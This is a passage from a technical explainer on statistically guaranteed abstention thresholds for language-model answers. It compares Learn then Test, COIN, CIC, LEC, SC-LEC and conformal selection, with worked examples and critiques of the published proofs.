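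1. Fix a list of thresholds before looking at the calibration data. For each one, the null hypothesis is that its true selective error rate exceeds α.
2. Compute a p-value for each threshold with the exact binomial test behind the sample floor. With n returned answers and w mistakes, it is P( Binomial(n, α) ≤ w ).
3. Apply a multiple-testing rule that keeps the chance of even one false rejection, known as the family-wise error rate, at or below δ. Rejecting a null hypothesis certifies the threshold.
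4. Use the loosest certified threshold, or abstain on every question if there is none.

The guarantee covers all certified thresholds at once, so the developer may choose among them in any way, even using the same calibration data. In the example, the p-values are 0.14%, 0.31%, 23% and 99.7%.

The simplest multiple-testing rule is the Bonferroni correction, which divides δ equally among the thresholds. With K thresholds, each has at most a δ/K chance of a false pass, so the chance of any false pass is at most δ, regardless of how the tests depend on each other. With four thresholds, a threshold passes if its p-value is at most 2.5%. The thresholds with 200 and 400 answers pass, and the developer uses the one with 400.

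Bonferroni becomes stricter as the list gets longer. The threshold with 400 answers would still pass on a list of about 30 thresholds. The experiments in *Learn then Test* use 1,001 evenly spaced thresholds, for which Bonferroni would require a p-value below 0.01%, and none of the four thresholds in the example would pass. Much of this strictness is unnecessary because neighbouring thresholds return nearly the same answers. *Learn then Test* also tried a bound that holds at every threshold at once, but it performed poorly in practice.

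### Testing from strict to loose

Fixed-sequence testing uses the fact that strict thresholds are more likely to be safe. The developer tests the thresholds in a preset order, usually from strict to loose, and runs each test at the full level δ. Testing stops at the first failure, and the developer uses the last threshold that passed.

Each test can use the full δ because the search stops at the first failure. Call a threshold bad if its true error rate exceeds α. The search can certify a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the sequence passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ. This argument doesn't assume that the error rate is monotone. If the rate rises above α and then falls again, the search may stop too early and lose coverage, but the guarantee still holds.

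In the example, the thresholds that return 200 and 400 answers pass, but the one that returns 600 fails, so the search stops without testing the one that returns 800. The system therefore answers about 40% of questions instead of the 60% that the measured error rate seemed to allow. The threshold with 600 answers had 54 wrong and would have passed with at most 50. If its measured error rate stayed at 9%, the developer would need about 1,600 returned answers to certify it.

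The order in which thresholds are tested must not depend on the labels. If the developer sorted the thresholds by measured error rate and tested the lowest first, a bad threshold with a lucky sample would move toward the front, and the first bad threshold tested would be one whose measured error rate happened to be low. Continuing after a failure causes the same problem, because it gives each later bad threshold its own chance of passing falsely.

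The starting point also affects whether the search can certify a threshold. A search that starts at the sample floor of 22 answers ends immediately if even one of them is wrong, and the system then abstains on every question. Starting at around 200 answers allows for some mistakes, but a search can also start too loosely. If the developer in the example started at 600, the first test would fail and the search would end before reaching the 400 answers it could have certified.

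The list of thresholds and the starting point can both come from the pilot that showed the target to be realistic. The starting point could be, for example, the confidence value at which the pilot's error rate was about half the target. In its image-classification experiment, *Learn then Test* instead dropped any threshold at which fewer than 25 answers were returned. That rule depends only on the number of answers returned, not on whether they are correct.

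When the best starting point is unclear, the developer can begin at several and divide δ equally among them. With starts at 200 and 400 answers, each sequence would test at 5%. An unlucky mistake could then stop one sequence but not the other. *Learn then Test* also describes a more general method, sequential graphical testing, in which each threshold starts with a share of δ. If a threshold passes its test, its share moves to its neighbours. Fixed-sequence testing is the special case where all of δ starts at the first threshold and moves to the next one after each pass.

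### Comparing the bounds

The search also depends on how the developer turns a count of mistakes into an upper limit. Here ê is the measured error rate among n returned answers.

The exact binomial limit, or Clopper–Pearson bound, is the error rate at which the probability of making no more mistakes than were observed is δ. It is at most α exactly when the p-value from *Learn then Test* is at most δ. The limit applies only when each answer is either right or wrong.

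Hoeffding's inequality also covers losses with partial credit, as long as they lie between 0 and 1. Its one-sided upper limit is

ê + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

The margin depends only on n, so it is the same whether 4% or 50% of the answers are wrong. This wastes data when mistakes are rare, because a low error rate varies less from sample to sample than one near 50%.

The empirical Bernstein bound uses the measured variance of the losses, v, which for right-or-wrong answers is ê(1 − ê). The form that Kotte used is

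ê + √( 2v · ln(2/δ) / n ) + 7 · ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

The middle term is small when mistakes are rare, but the last term is large for small samples. The table shows all three bounds for the example.

| Answered | Wrong | Measured rate | Exact binomial | Empirical Bernstein | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 8 | 4.0% | 6.4% | 10.9% | 11.6% |
| 400 | 24 | 6.0% | 7.8% | 10.7% | 11.4% |
| 600 | 54 | 9.0% | 10.7% | 13.0% | 13.4% |
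| 800 | 104 | 13.0% | 14.7% | 16.8% | 16.8% |

Only the exact binomial bound certifies a threshold, and it allows the model to return 400 answers. Hoeffding's and Bernstein's inequalities both fail at every threshold, though Bernstein's comes closer. At a measured error rate of 6%, Hoeffding's inequality would need 720 returned answers to certify a 10% target.

In a betting test, we start with one unit of money and bet, answer by answer, that the error rate is below α. With a stake κ, each right answer multiplies the money by 1 + κα and each wrong answer multiplies it by 1 − κ(1 − α). If the true error rate is α or higher, the bets do not make money on average, and the chance of ever reaching 1/δ units is at most δ. With δ = 10%, the threshold passes if we end with at least ten units.

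In the example, a stake of 0.5 multiplies the money by 1.05 for a right answer and by 0.55 for a wrong one. The test ends with about 98 units after 200 answers and 54 after 400, so both thresholds pass. Almost nothing is left after 600 answers, and even the best constant stake, chosen with hindsight, would have turned one unit into only 1.4. The betting test therefore certifies the same threshold as the exact binomial bound.

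Kotte's version adjusts the stake to the answers seen so far, up to a maximum of 0.5. The result then depends on the order of the answers, so Kotte runs the test in 22 preset orders and keeps the lowest final amount. The test also works with partial credit, so it is useful for tasks such as data extraction, where an output can be mostly right.

For right-or-wrong answers, the exact binomial bound is the natural choice because it is never looser than Hoeffding's, and a betting test with a fixed stake cannot certify any error count that the binomial bound rejects. Kotte's comparison left it out, although it would have applied to the question-answering and multiple-choice tasks. Kotte also used ln(2/δ) in Hoeffding's inequality, but the one-sided version needs only ln(1/δ). This made the margin 14% wider at δ = 10%, so Hoeffding's bound may have produced fewer certificates than it could have.

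The formulas also explain why Hoeffding outperformed Bernstein at looser targets in Kotte's tests. As the error rate approaches 50%, the variance approaches its maximum of 1/4, and using the measured variance no longer tightens the Bernstein bound enough to offset its last term. With δ = 10% and fewer than 35 returned answers, Kotte's version of Bernstein is looser than Hoeffding whatever the variance.

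### COIN and CIC

Two recent methods apply these bounds to language models and claim a guarantee for the selected threshold. Their proofs cover different things.

*COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2025; published at AAAI 2026) counts the returned answers and mistakes at each threshold and uses them to compute an exact binomial or Hoeffding upper limit on the error rate. It selects the loosest threshold for which this limit, and the limit at every stricter threshold, is at most α. It computes each limit with the full δ instead of dividing δ among the thresholds.

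COIN's appendix proves its bounds for one fixed threshold. It shows that the answers returned at that threshold behave like independent draws, so each bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The paper extends the guarantee to the selected threshold without a separate proof, saying that its selection rule makes a Bonferroni correction unnecessary.

The fixed-sequence argument can fill this gap if the developer presets the list of thresholds and starts at a sensible point, because requiring every stricter threshold to pass is the same as stopping at the first failure. Taken literally, though, COIN's rule also covers thresholds that return a single answer. Even if that answer is right, the exact upper limit on the error rate is 95% at the paper's δ of 5%, so no threshold could satisfy the rule.

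COIN's practical instructions are looser. They omit the condition on stricter thresholds and have the developer take the largest uncertainty cut-off whose limit is at most α, because the true error rate is nearly monotone. This is unsafe even if the true rate rises steadily, because each threshold tested beyond the safe range adds to the chance that an unsafe one passes by luck. The conference version by Wang and colleagues also claims that the true error rate at the selected threshold is below the computed limit, not just below α. Fixed-sequence testing does not guarantee this stronger claim.

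CIC, a confidence-interval-based calibration framework, has a more complete proof. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) first proves its bounds for one fixed threshold. A second theorem covers the choice among K preset thresholds by giving each a failure probability of δ/K, which is the Bonferroni correction. The paper states its assumption as exchangeability, but the proof uses independence and is sound when the questions are independent.

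The algorithm printed in the paper instead tests every confidence value in the calibration set at the full δ and updates the result whenever a threshold passes. Because it continues after a failure, it is not fixed-sequence testing, although Dong and Shinnou call it that, and their theorem does not cover it. They acknowledge that the exact guarantee is cleanest with a preset list, extra data, or a correction for multiple tests. A developer can repair the algorithm by testing each of K preset thresholds at δ/K, or by choosing a starting point and stopping at the first failure.

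The experiments do not establish whether the uncorrected searches are safe. Both papers report test error averaged over 100 random splits, and these averages are mostly below the target, but a high-probability guarantee limits the share of calibration sets that lead to a bad threshold. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice benchmark, CIC with the exact bound and Qwen2.5-7B had an average error of 9.2% at a 10% target, with a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points. If the errors were normally distributed, about one split in eight would have had a test error above 10%. Some of those splits would have exceeded 10% because of chance in the test set, so this estimate does not prove that the guarantee was violated.

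Dong and Shinnou's experiments support using the exact binomial bound rather than Hoeffding's. On TriviaQA with a 5% target, their search with Hoeffding's bound found no threshold in any split for six of seven models. With the exact bound, it found one in every split for four of the seven.

On any given calibration set, the exact bound returns at least as many answers as Hoeffding under the same search. COIN appears to show the opposite in one comparison on CommonsenseQA. With Vicuna-13B and a 25% error target, the system kept 92% of right answers with Hoeffding and 79% with the exact bound. But Wang and colleagues score a split as zero whenever its test error exceeds the target. The exact bound allows thresholds whose error is closer to the target, so small fluctuations in the test set push the error above the target on more splits.

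### Certifying coverage as well

A bound on the error rate gives little information about how often the system will answer. In the example, the system answered 40% of the calibration questions, but its true coverage may be lower. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Yu and Liu, 2026) bounds the selective error rate from above, and the coverage and the system's usefulness from below. All three bounds hold at once with probability at least 1 − δ, even though the developer chooses the threshold after seeing the results.

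Yu and Liu measure usefulness by giving each returned answer a value and charging a fixed cost for each abstention. If an answer is worth 1 and an abstention costs 0.2, a system with 40% coverage has an average usefulness of 0.4 − 0.12 = 0.28. Their method allows two thresholds, one for the form of the output and one for abstention. It needs three separate sets of data: one to train the model and the confidence signal, one to fix the list of threshold pairs and the targets, and one to compute the certificate. It then works as follows:

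1. For each pair of thresholds, give every certification question a score of 0 if the system abstains, and of its loss minus α if the system answers. With α = 10%, a wrong answer scores 0.9 and a right one −0.1. The true average score is at most zero exactly when the selective error rate is at most α.
2. Compute an upper limit on the average score with an empirical Bernstein bound, a lower limit on coverage with an exact binomial bound, and a lower limit on usefulness. The failure probabilities for all pairs and all bounds together add up to at most δ.
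3. Keep the pairs that meet the error target and the minimum coverage, and choose the one with the highest lower limit on usefulness. If there are none, report that the targets are infeasible.

For the threshold with 400 answers, the average score is (24 × 0.9 − 376 × 0.1)/1,000 = −0.016. Abstentions count as zeros, so the method does not have to divide by the coverage, which is uncertain.

For right-or-wrong answers, the main contribution of Yu and Liu's certificate is its guarantees on coverage and usefulness, not a tighter error bound. Its margin grows in proportion to 1/√coverage, and the exact binomial bound's margin grows at roughly the same rate because it also uses only returned answers. The certificate's margin is much smaller at low coverage than that of a simple Hoeffding bound over all questions, which grows in proportion to 1/coverage when converted into a selective error rate.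 At 4% coverage, the scaling factor is 5 for the certificate and 25 for the Hoeffding bound.

Yu and Liu tested the certificate on images rather than language. On COCO, a collection of images of everyday scenes, it certified coverage 22 percentage points higher than a Hoeffding-based method did. The Hoeffding-based method did better on ADE20K, another image collection.

A developer who needs only a minimum coverage can add that requirement to the earlier procedure. For example, a total failure probability of 10% can be split to allow 8% for the error-rate guarantee and 2% for an exact lower limit on coverage. The 2% must bound the chance that the coverage limit fails at any threshold on the list, because the developer will not know in advance which one the search will select.

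## Setting the threshold with a guarantee on average

High-probability bounds reduce coverage. In the last section's example, with 1,000 graded questions and a 10% target, the exact binomial bound certified a threshold at which 400 answers were returned, although the measured error rate was only 9% at 600 answers. A guarantee on average might recover some of that coverage, because it needs no margin against an unlucky calibration set. Conformal risk control gives such a guarantee for the joint error rate. For the selective error rate, the first attempt had a faulty proof, and the repairs lose much of the extra coverage.

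### LEC and its running total

Wang, Aniri and colleagues (2026), in *LEC*, turn the limit on the selective error rate into a limit on an expected sum. LEC stands for linear expectation constraints. Let A be 1 if the system answers a question and 0 if it abstains, and let W be 1 if the model's answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. With averages taken over calibration sets and new questions,

selective error rate = E[W × A] / E[A]

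The denominator is the coverage. If it is above zero, we can multiply both sides of "selective error rate ≤ α" by it and rearrange:

E[ (W − α) × A ] ≤ 0

Each question therefore has a score of (W − α) × A, the same score that Yu and Liu use. With α = 10%, one wrong answer cancels nine right ones. LEC sets the threshold as follows:

1. Sort the calibration questions from most to least confident.
2. Go down the list and keep a running total of the scores. Each right answer lowers it by α, and each wrong answer raises it by 1 − α.
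3. Choose the loosest threshold at which the total is −1 or lower. If there is none, abstain on everything.

The −1 allows for the new question, whose score is always below 1. In the example, the totals at 200, 400, 600 and 800 answers are −12, −16, −6 and +24, so LEC would return at least 600 answers. At a 10% target, LEC needs only ten returned answers without a mistake to get started, while a high-probability guarantee with δ = 10% needs 22. In the LEC experiments on TriviaQA, with Qwen2.5-14B and a 5% target, LEC kept 72% of the right answers and the exact binomial bound kept 62%.

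### Why the conformal argument fails

Wang and colleagues claimed that LEC keeps the average selective error rate at or below α whenever the questions are exchangeable. Their proof uses the argument for conformal risk control, which requires a loss that never increases as the threshold gets stricter. But LEC's total loss can increase, because a stricter threshold can remove correct answers.

The faulty step in the proof assumes that the new question is still interchangeable with the calibration questions after the search has chosen a threshold. But the search picks a threshold at which the calibration scores add up to −1 or less, so those scores are low partly by luck. The new question had no influence on the choice, so its score is not selected to be low in the same way.

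Wang and colleagues give an exact counterexample in their later paper on SC-LEC, a corrected version of the method. Three of LEC's seven authors, including the first, also wrote the later paper. The counterexample sorts questions into four groups by confidence:

| Group | Share of questions | Model's answers | True selective error rate if the system answers this group and all above it |
|---|---|---|---|
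| Most confident | 10% | All right | 0% |
| Second | 10% | All wrong | 50% |
| Third | 40% | All right | 17% |
| Least confident | 40% | All wrong | 50% |

The target error rate is 20%, and the calibration set has 25 questions. The true error rate meets the target at coverages up to 12.5% and between 50% and 62.5%. Wang and colleagues enumerated all 3,276 ways 25 questions can fall into the four groups and weighted each by its probability. LEC abstains on every question for 54% of calibration sets, its average coverage is 26%, and its selective error rate is 20.8%.

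The excess comes from luck in the calibration set. Even at the best thresholds, the expected total for 25 questions is only −0.5, so the search can find a threshold only if the calibration set looks better than the population. If the set contains many questions from the third group, the total falls well below −1. The search then uses up the surplus by adding answers from the last group, which are all wrong.

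The error rate in the counterexample exceeds the target by only 0.8 percentage points, and Wang and colleagues chose this case after examining 33 combinations of distribution and sample size. It disproves LEC's theorem but does not show that the rule usually misses its target. Read literally, the formula in the LEC paper places the threshold at the confidence of the first rejected answer instead of the last accepted one, which raises the error rate in the counterexample to 25%.

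On real questions, LEC's pooled error rate exceeded the target in 21 of 60 settings, by less than half a percentage point in 18 of those 21. The largest excess was on TriviaQA with Qwen2.5-7B and a 5% target, where the system answered only 2.6% of questions and got 7.3% of those wrong. These figures come from repeated splits of the same question sets, so they are weaker evidence than the exact calculation.

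### Stability instead of monotonicity

Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, shows that an average guarantee holds even without a monotone loss if the rule is stable, meaning that its losses change little when one question is removed from the calibration set.

For abstention, Angelopoulos adds α to the score so that the loss lies between 0 and 1. An abstention then costs α, a right answer 0 and a wrong answer 1, and the selective error rate is at most α exactly when the expected loss is at most α. Now take all n + 1 questions, including the new one. Let λ* be a reference threshold set on all of them, λ(−i) the threshold set without question i, and L(i, λ) the loss on question i at threshold λ. The rule is β-stable if

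E[ average of L(i, λ(−i)) ] ≤ E[ average of L(i, λ*) ] + β

where both averages run over the n + 1 questions. The theorem states that if the reference threshold has an expected loss of at most α − β, the deployed rule has an expected loss of at most α.

In the proof, the left side is an average over n + 1 repetitions of the deployment, each with a different question as the new one. Under exchangeability, every repetition has the same expected loss as the real deployment, so the left side equals the expected loss of the deployed system. Likewise, the right side equals the expected loss of the reference threshold plus β. For monotone losses, β is zero and the theorem reduces to ordinary conformal risk control.

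The LEC counterexample fits this account. The average score is −0.0227 at the reference threshold, which is set on all 26 questions. Leaving out the question under test adds 0.0248 to the expected score, making it positive.

To bound β for abstention, let K be the largest number of ranks by which the threshold moves when any one question is removed. The loss on question i changes only if the threshold crosses that question, so question i must lie within K ranks of λ*. At most 2K questions are that close, and for targets below 50% each loss changes by at most 1 − α. This gives

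β = 2 × (1 − α) × E[K] / (n + 1)

With 999 calibration questions, a 10% target and an average K of 5, β is 0.009.

E[K] is hard to find. Angelopoulos bounds it by the expected number of ranks at which the running error rate lies in a thin band just above α. With a good confidence signal, the error rate passes through this band quickly, which suggests a small K. But the bound does not account for jumps in the threshold. Suppose 30 sorted answers consist of one right, ten wrong, nine right and ten wrong, and the target is 50%. The loosest passing threshold returns 20 answers. If one of the nine right answers is removed, it returns only two. The threshold moves by 18 ranks, but only six ranks lie in the band. The LEC counterexample also has two separate ranges of safe thresholds.

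Angelopoulos estimates β with the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the calibration set and measures the leave-one-out gap on each. For an ImageNet classifier with 1,000 calibration images and a 10% target, the estimate was 0.006. The uncorrected rule was slightly less than 90% accurate on the images it answered, and the corrected rule was slightly more than 90% accurate. Angelopoulos leaves a proof for the bootstrap estimate to future work, so this correction has no finite-sample guarantee.

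### Dividing the slack by coverage

If the expected loss is at most α + β, the expected score is at most β. To convert this into a selective error rate, we have to divide by coverage:

selective error rate = α + (expected score / coverage) ≤ α + β / coverage

A β of 0.006 therefore adds one percentage point at 60% coverage but six at 10%, which makes the guarantee weakest for systems that answer few questions.

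Corollary 3 in the February 2026 preprint by Angelopoulos adds β to the limit on the selective error rate without dividing it by the coverage. Wang and colleagues point out that the conversion above does not imply this limit, and a simple case shows that the corollary is false. Suppose the model is wrong on every question. Angelopoulos's rule then sets the threshold at the highest confidence in the calibration set and returns an answer only if the new question has a higher confidence. This happens with probability 1/(n + 1), and the answer is always wrong. Removing one question moves the threshold by at most one rank, so with n = 999 and α = 10%, β is 0.0018. The corollary would limit the selective error rate to about 10.2%, but the actual rate is 100%. Dividing β by the coverage of 0.1% gives a correct limit, but it is useless because it is above 100%.

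### How SC-LEC limits the search

SC-LEC aims for α itself, without slack. It starts from a threshold that is safer than necessary and restricts how far the search can go beyond it. The method uses three separate sets of questions:

1. Use the confidence values in the first set to list candidate starting thresholds. The experiments used 20.
2. On the second set, compute an upper limit on the expected score of each candidate, splitting δ among them. Choose a candidate whose limit is below zero, and call the distance from zero its margin, η.
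3. Calculate from η how many further answers, h, the search may add.
4. On the third set, check the starting threshold and the next h answers down the list. Use the loosest threshold at which the running total is low enough, or abstain on everything if there is none.

The true margin of a starting threshold is its coverage multiplied by the gap between α and its error rate. If the target α is 10%, a threshold with 40% coverage and a 6% error rate has a margin of 0.4 × 0.04 = 0.016. A threshold with a very low error rate can still have a small margin if its coverage is low.

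Wang and colleagues offer two certificates for choosing h. The direct certificate accepts a total of zero or lower and rests on this bound:

expected score ≤ −η × (1 − q) + (1 − α) × h / (n + 1)

q is an upper limit on the chance that the starting threshold has a positive total on the third set. The first term is the safety that the starting threshold provides. The second covers the worst case for the added answers, in which the new question falls among the h extra ranks, with probability at most h/(n + 1), and its answer is wrong. The developer uses the largest h that keeps the bound at or below zero.

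With a known margin of 0.016 and 999 calibration questions, q is about 21% and h is 14. The search could therefore extend from about 400 answers to 414, while LEC would have reached 600 or more. Most of the difference comes from assuming that all the added answers could be wrong.

The stability certificate follows Angelopoulos's approach. It requires a total of −c or lower, where the buffer c must cover the harm from threshold shifts, roughly 1 − α for each of the h ranks. In one run at a 20% target, it allowed 190 extra ranks with a buffer of 154, while the direct certificate allowed 275 from the same starting threshold. Wang and colleagues prove that, for targets up to one third, the direct certificate lets the model answer at least as many questions as the stability certificate when both use their default settings and the same starting threshold.

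### What the SC-LEC guarantee averages over

The failure probability δ applies only to the choice of starting threshold and margin. With probability at least 1 − δ, that choice is sound, in which case the selective error rate is at most α on average over the third set and new questions. The threshold from one particular third set can still have an error rate above α.

The failure probability also does not account for how rarely certification succeeds. In an example by Wang and colleagues, a model has a 40% error rate at every confidence level and the target is 20%. With 20 certification questions and δ = 5%, the one candidate threshold passes only if all 20 answers are right, which happens about four times in 100,000. Otherwise, the system abstains. When it does answer, it is wrong 40% of the time, so its selective error rate over all runs is 40%. Balaji found the same weakness in high-probability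 methods.

The starting threshold has a stronger guarantee than the final one. Its true expected score is below zero with probability at least 1 − δ, so its selective error rate is below α with the same probability. Expanding the threshold allows more answers but loses this guarantee. On CommonsenseQA with Qwen2.5-32B and a 20% target, the direct certificate added about ten answers per 100 questions, and 23% of those were wrong. The total error rate stayed at 7.8% because the original answers were wrong much less often.

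The extra answers usually did not make up for the cautious starting threshold. *Learn then Test*, which certifies the actual threshold with high probability, answered more questions than the direct certificate in 51 of 60 settings and fewer in six. In the CommonsenseQA case, it answered 99.9% of questions, while SC-LEC answered 77.5% with the same number of labels. Much of this gap comes from starting SC-LEC at the threshold with the largest margin. When Wang and colleagues started from the loosest certified threshold instead, SC-LEC's coverage at that target came within 2.5 percentage points of *Learn then Test* for all four models on CommonsenseQA. Most of the coverage then came from the starting threshold, which already had a high-probability guarantee.

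### Preset lists and large samples

Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, keep almost the same search rule as LEC but restrict it to m thresholds chosen in advance. They assume independent questions and at least one threshold, at the end of the list, with a true expected loss of at most α. Abstaining on everything meets this condition, because its loss is exactly α. The expected loss of the chosen threshold is then at most α + D, where

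D = √( ln(2m) / (2n) ) + 1 / ( 2√( 2n × ln(2m) ) )

With 100 thresholds, D is 5.6 percentage points for 1,000 graded questions and 1.8 points for 10,000. For abstention, D must also be divided by coverage, so at a 10% target and 40% coverage, 1,000 questions would guarantee only that the selective error rate is at most about 24%.

A developer can remove the excess by aiming for α − D, but the end of the list must then have an expected loss of at most α − D, so abstaining on everything no longer qualifies. With 1,000 questions and a 10% target, even a threshold that returned no wrong answers would need 56% coverage. Aldirawi and colleagues prove that the excess is of the order √(log m / n) for some distributions, so a better proof could not remove it for this rule, though a different rule might do better.

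According to Wang and colleagues, Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, calibrate with a monotone version of the loss and provide asymptotic control, which holds as the calibration set grows without limit. A developer with 500 graded questions cannot determine from this guarantee alone how far the error rate could be above the target.

The table compares the finite-sample results for the selective error rate, averaged over calibration sets.

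| Method | Assumption about the questions | What else it needs | Limit on the selective error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEC | Exchangeable | Nothing | α claimed, but the counterexample disproves it |
| Stability | Exchangeable | A valid bound on β | α + β / coverage |
| SC-LEC | Independent | A starting threshold with a certified margin | α, unless the certification set was unlucky |
| Preset list | Independent | A list of m thresholds | α + D / coverage |

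### When an average guarantee is worth using

For a single deployment, a high-probability method remains the better choice. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that *Learn then Test* may be preferable for a fixed deployment and that their experiments show no practical advantage over it under the same guarantee.

If one certified starting threshold can serve many later calibrations, the developer pays for the certification labels only once, which makes SC-LEC more useful to an organisation that recalibrates often. The threshold can be reused only while the system and the distribution of questions stay the same.

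LEC's original rule, or Angelopoulos's rule with a bootstrap correction, can be useful where an error rate slightly above the target is tolerable. Both are most reliable with thousands of graded questions, high coverage and an error rate that crosses the target only once. A developer who uses either should treat α as a target, not a guaranteed limit, and measure the error rate on separate graded questions before deployment.

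## Selecting trustworthy answers from a batch

A threshold set in advance lets a system decide on each question as it arrives, but some systems can wait until they have a whole batch of answers. A hospital might have a model draft reports on the day's X-rays overnight and, in the morning, give doctors the reliable drafts and leave the rest to radiologists. By then the hospital has a confidence value for every draft and can use all of these values to decide how many drafts to release.

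The hospital wants to release as many correct drafts as possible while keeping the FDR, the expected share of wrong answers among those released, at or below α. *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (Jin and Candès, 2022) presents a method for this, conformal selection, originally for shortlisting job applicants and drug candidates. Its drug example shows why a guarantee averaged over all cases is not enough. Only 3% of the molecules in one dataset were active against HIV. Jin and Candès built prediction sets that contained the truth 90% of the time, then picked the molecules whose set contained only "active". About 80% of those picks were inactive. When the sets contained the truth 99% of the time, more than 35% of the picks were still inactive.

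### A p-value for each answer

Conformal selection runs a separate hypothesis test on each answer in the batch. The null hypothesis is that the answer is wrong, and rejecting it means releasing the answer. The evidence comes from the wrong answers in the calibration set. If few of them have confidence as high as the new answer's, a wrong answer would rarely look this good. The conformal p-value expresses this as a number:

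p = (1 + number of wrong calibration answers with at least the same confidence) / (n + 1)

Suppose that among 99 calibration answers, only one wrong answer is at least as confident as the new answer. The p-value is then (1 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.02. If 54 wrong answers are at least as confident, the p-value is 0.55. A more confident answer never has a higher p-value than a less confident one.

In an ordinary test, a p-value falls below 0.05 for at most 5% of cases in which the null hypothesis is true. A conformal p-value has a weaker property. For any t,

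P( p ≤ t and the answer is wrong ) ≤ t

Suppose the base error rate is 40% and the calibration set is very large. About 12.5% of wrong answers then have p-values of 0.05 or less, and these make up 5% of all answers. With ordinary p-values, at most 5% of wrong answers would have p-values that low. Jin and Candès attribute the difference to the hypothesis being random, since both an answer's correctness and its p-value depend on the question. The weaker guarantee, which limits these errors to 5% of all answers, is still enough to control the FDR.

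### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure turns the p-values into a decision for the whole batch of m answers:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the k-th smallest with a limit of α × k/m.
3. Find the largest k whose p-value is within its limit, and release the k answers with the smallest p-values. If there is no such k, release nothing.

The table shows the procedure for five new answers with 99 calibration answers and α = 20%.

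| k | Wrong calibration answers at least as confident | p-value | Limit | Estimated share wrong if the system releases k answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 10% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 12.5% |
| 3 | 8 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 15% |
| 4 | 29 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 37.5% |
| 5 | 54 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 55% |

The system releases the first three answers, and the last column shows why. A p-value of 0.09 means that roughly 9% of all answers are both wrong and at least this confident, so a batch of five should contain about 0.45 such answers. Dividing 0.45 by the three released answers gives an estimated error rate of 15%. The procedure releases as many answers as it can while this estimate stays at or below α.

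The limit for an answer depends on the rest of the batch. Suppose the answer with a p-value of 0.09 arrived with four worse ones, at 0.30, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.60. The batch should still contain about 0.45 wrong answers with p-values of 0.09 or less. Releasing only that one answer would make the estimated share of wrong answers 45%, so the system releases nothing. The rest of the batch can also help an answer get released. If the three smallest p-values were 0.05, 0.06 and 0.09, the system would release all three answers, even though 0.05 is above the limit of 0.04 for the smallest p-value.

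Two simpler rules use a fixed limit. The first releases every answer with a p-value of at most α, which controls only the joint error rate. The second uses the Bonferroni limit, α/m, which keeps the chance of releasing any wrong answer below α. In the example, this limit is 0.04, so the system would release only the first answer. The Benjamini-Hochberg limit starts at α/m and rises towards α as more answers qualify.

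### Why the proof needs exchangeability

If the system releases three of the five answers, the p-value limit is 0.12. A wrong answer can meet that limit only if it is among the 12 most confident wrong answers in a pool made up of itself and the 99 calibration answers. Under exchangeability, each of the 100 answers in the pool is equally likely to be the new one, so the chance that a given new answer is both wrong and released is at most 12%. It would make up a third of the released answers, so it adds at most 4 percentage points to the FDR, and the five answers together add at most 20 points, which is α. The bound is the same for k releases, because the chance is at most k × 4% and each wrong answer makes up 1/k of the released answers.

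This argument treats the number of releases as fixed, although it depends on the same calibration answers. As *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) notes, the p-values in a batch depend on each other because they share a calibration set. Jin and Candès handle this by analysing one answer at a time. If that answer is wrong and the system releases it, the other four answers and the pool of 100 determine the number of releases, regardless of which member of the pool is the new one, so the equal-chances argument still works.

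The proof requires each new question to be exchangeable with the calibration questions even when the rest of the batch is known. A batch can fail this condition although each question looks typical by itself. Suppose each night's batch is five X-rays from a single hospital ward, picked at random that night, while the calibration set mixes all wards. Anyone who knew four of the reports could infer the ward of the fifth, so the fifth would not be exchangeable with the calibration reports.

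A developer can avoid this problem by drawing the calibration set from the batch. With a backlog of 5,000 support emails, people could grade the model's answers to 500 picked at random, and the system could then select from its answers to the other 4,500. The random draw makes the two groups exchangeable, regardless of where the emails came from. Jin and Candès give a similar example, in which a laboratory tests a random sample of molecules from a fixed library.

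The rule includes no margin for an unlucky calibration set. It closely resembles taking the loosest threshold whose measured error rate is at most α, which does not give a high-probability guarantee. The rule still controls the FDR because the FDR is an average over calibration sets as well as batches. A developer who reuses one calibration set for many large batches may therefore have an error rate above α in most of them.

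### Conformal Alignment

Gui and colleagues adapted conformal selection to generated text in Conformal Alignment. The method randomly splits a set of reference questions for which the model's answers have been graded. One part is used to train a predictor of whether an answer is right, and the other is the calibration set. The predictor then assigns a confidence value to each answer in the calibration set and the new batch, and the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure selects answers from the new batch. In the main experiments, the predictor was a logistic regression that combined the model's self-evaluation with measures of agreement among 20 sampled answers.

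The experiments used 8,000 questions from TriviaQA and 7,700 from CoQA, a benchmark of questions about a given passage. The answers came from OPT-13B and Llama-2-13B-chat, both much less capable than current models. In each run, the method selected from a batch of 500 answers, using 100, 500 or 2,000 reference questions. Gui and colleagues averaged the results over 500 runs.

On TriviaQA, the achieved FDR stayed close to the target until the target was loose enough for the system to release every answer. It then levelled off at the models' base error rates, about 50% for OPT-13B and 25% for Llama-2-13B-chat. With a 5% target, power, the average share of correct answers that the system releases, was about 50% for Llama-2-13B-chat and almost zero for OPT-13B.

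For Llama-2-13B-chat, a power of 50% means that the system answered about 39% of all questions. The abstention floor would have allowed 79%, so the predictor's imperfect ranking roughly halved coverage. OPT-13B could in principle have answered 53% of questions at the same target, but the predictor could not pick out a group of answers that was 95% right.

In one run with Llama-2-13B-chat, the cut-off on the predictor's output was 0.388. The model wrongly named de Havilland as the maker of the Hastings aircraft, which Handley Page built. The predictor scored this answer 0.083, so the system withheld it. "The Undertones", the correct name of Feargal Sharkey's band, scored 0.938 and passed. "Kit Kat Klub", the answer that the grader marked wrong for its spelling, also passed, with a score of 0.505. The cut-off can be this low because safer answers offset the doubtful ones.

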